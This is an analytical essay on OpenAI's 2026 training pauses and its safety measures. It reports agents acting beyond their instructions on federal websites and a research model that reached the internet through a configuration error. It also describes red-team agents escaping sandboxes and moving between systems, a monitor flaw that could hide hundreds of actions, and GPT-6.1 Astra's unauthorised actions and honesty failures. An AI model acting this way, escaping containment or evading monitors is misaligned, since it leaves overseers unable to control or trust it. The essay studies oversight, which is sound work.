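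OpenAI stopped training again in September, but news reports differ about why. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. It dated the pause to hours after the company disclosed those incidents on 25 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributed the pause to a research model that got limited internet access through a configuration error. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on 1 October after 11 days. That puts the start of the pause at 20 September, five days before the disclosure, so the research model was probably the trigger. The cause matters because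 a safeguard against one of these problems might not address the other.

The condition for restarting was also much vaguer than in August. OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a test that nobody outside the company could apply. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI expected that it would have to pause again as other problems emerged.

During the delay, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the environments where it trains its models. ANI reports that the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped from their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and cut off internet access for training. In option-value terms this was a good delay, because it took only eleven days and the company spent them on tests that revealed flaws it could act on.

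According to ANI, OpenAI said only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. Harder ways may exist, and a stronger model may find them easier. The Straits Times reported that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, had found several weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The public learned on 23 October that training had restarted 22 days earlier, so nobody outside the company could have objected beforehand.

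GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case from the models whose training OpenAI had paused, according to a report quoted by thezvi. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against its unauthorised actions. The two are related, because a model that keeps trying to get past obstacles may also try to get past rules.

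Withholding the model was also the easiest of these decisions. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, so customers lost only an upgrade. Tests had revealed the faults before anyone outside the company was exposed to them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra arrived seven weeks later, with claims of better spreadsheets, slides and scientific work. To judge whether the wait achieved its purpose, an assessor would need GPT-6.2's results on the tests of honesty and authority that GPT-6.1 did badly on.

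By November 2026 both training pauses were over, and OpenAI had made some of the measures it took during them routine. It now divides a model's progress into research, use by its own staff and release to the public, with a safety review before each advance. OpenAI trusts the model least in the research stage, so it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. As the model gets more freedom, the company relies more on the model's alignment. This resembles Asilomar's rule of matching containment to risk, but scientists from many laboratories set the levels together at Asilomar, while OpenAI sets its own. The company writes only that its safety advisers "may" review the decisions.
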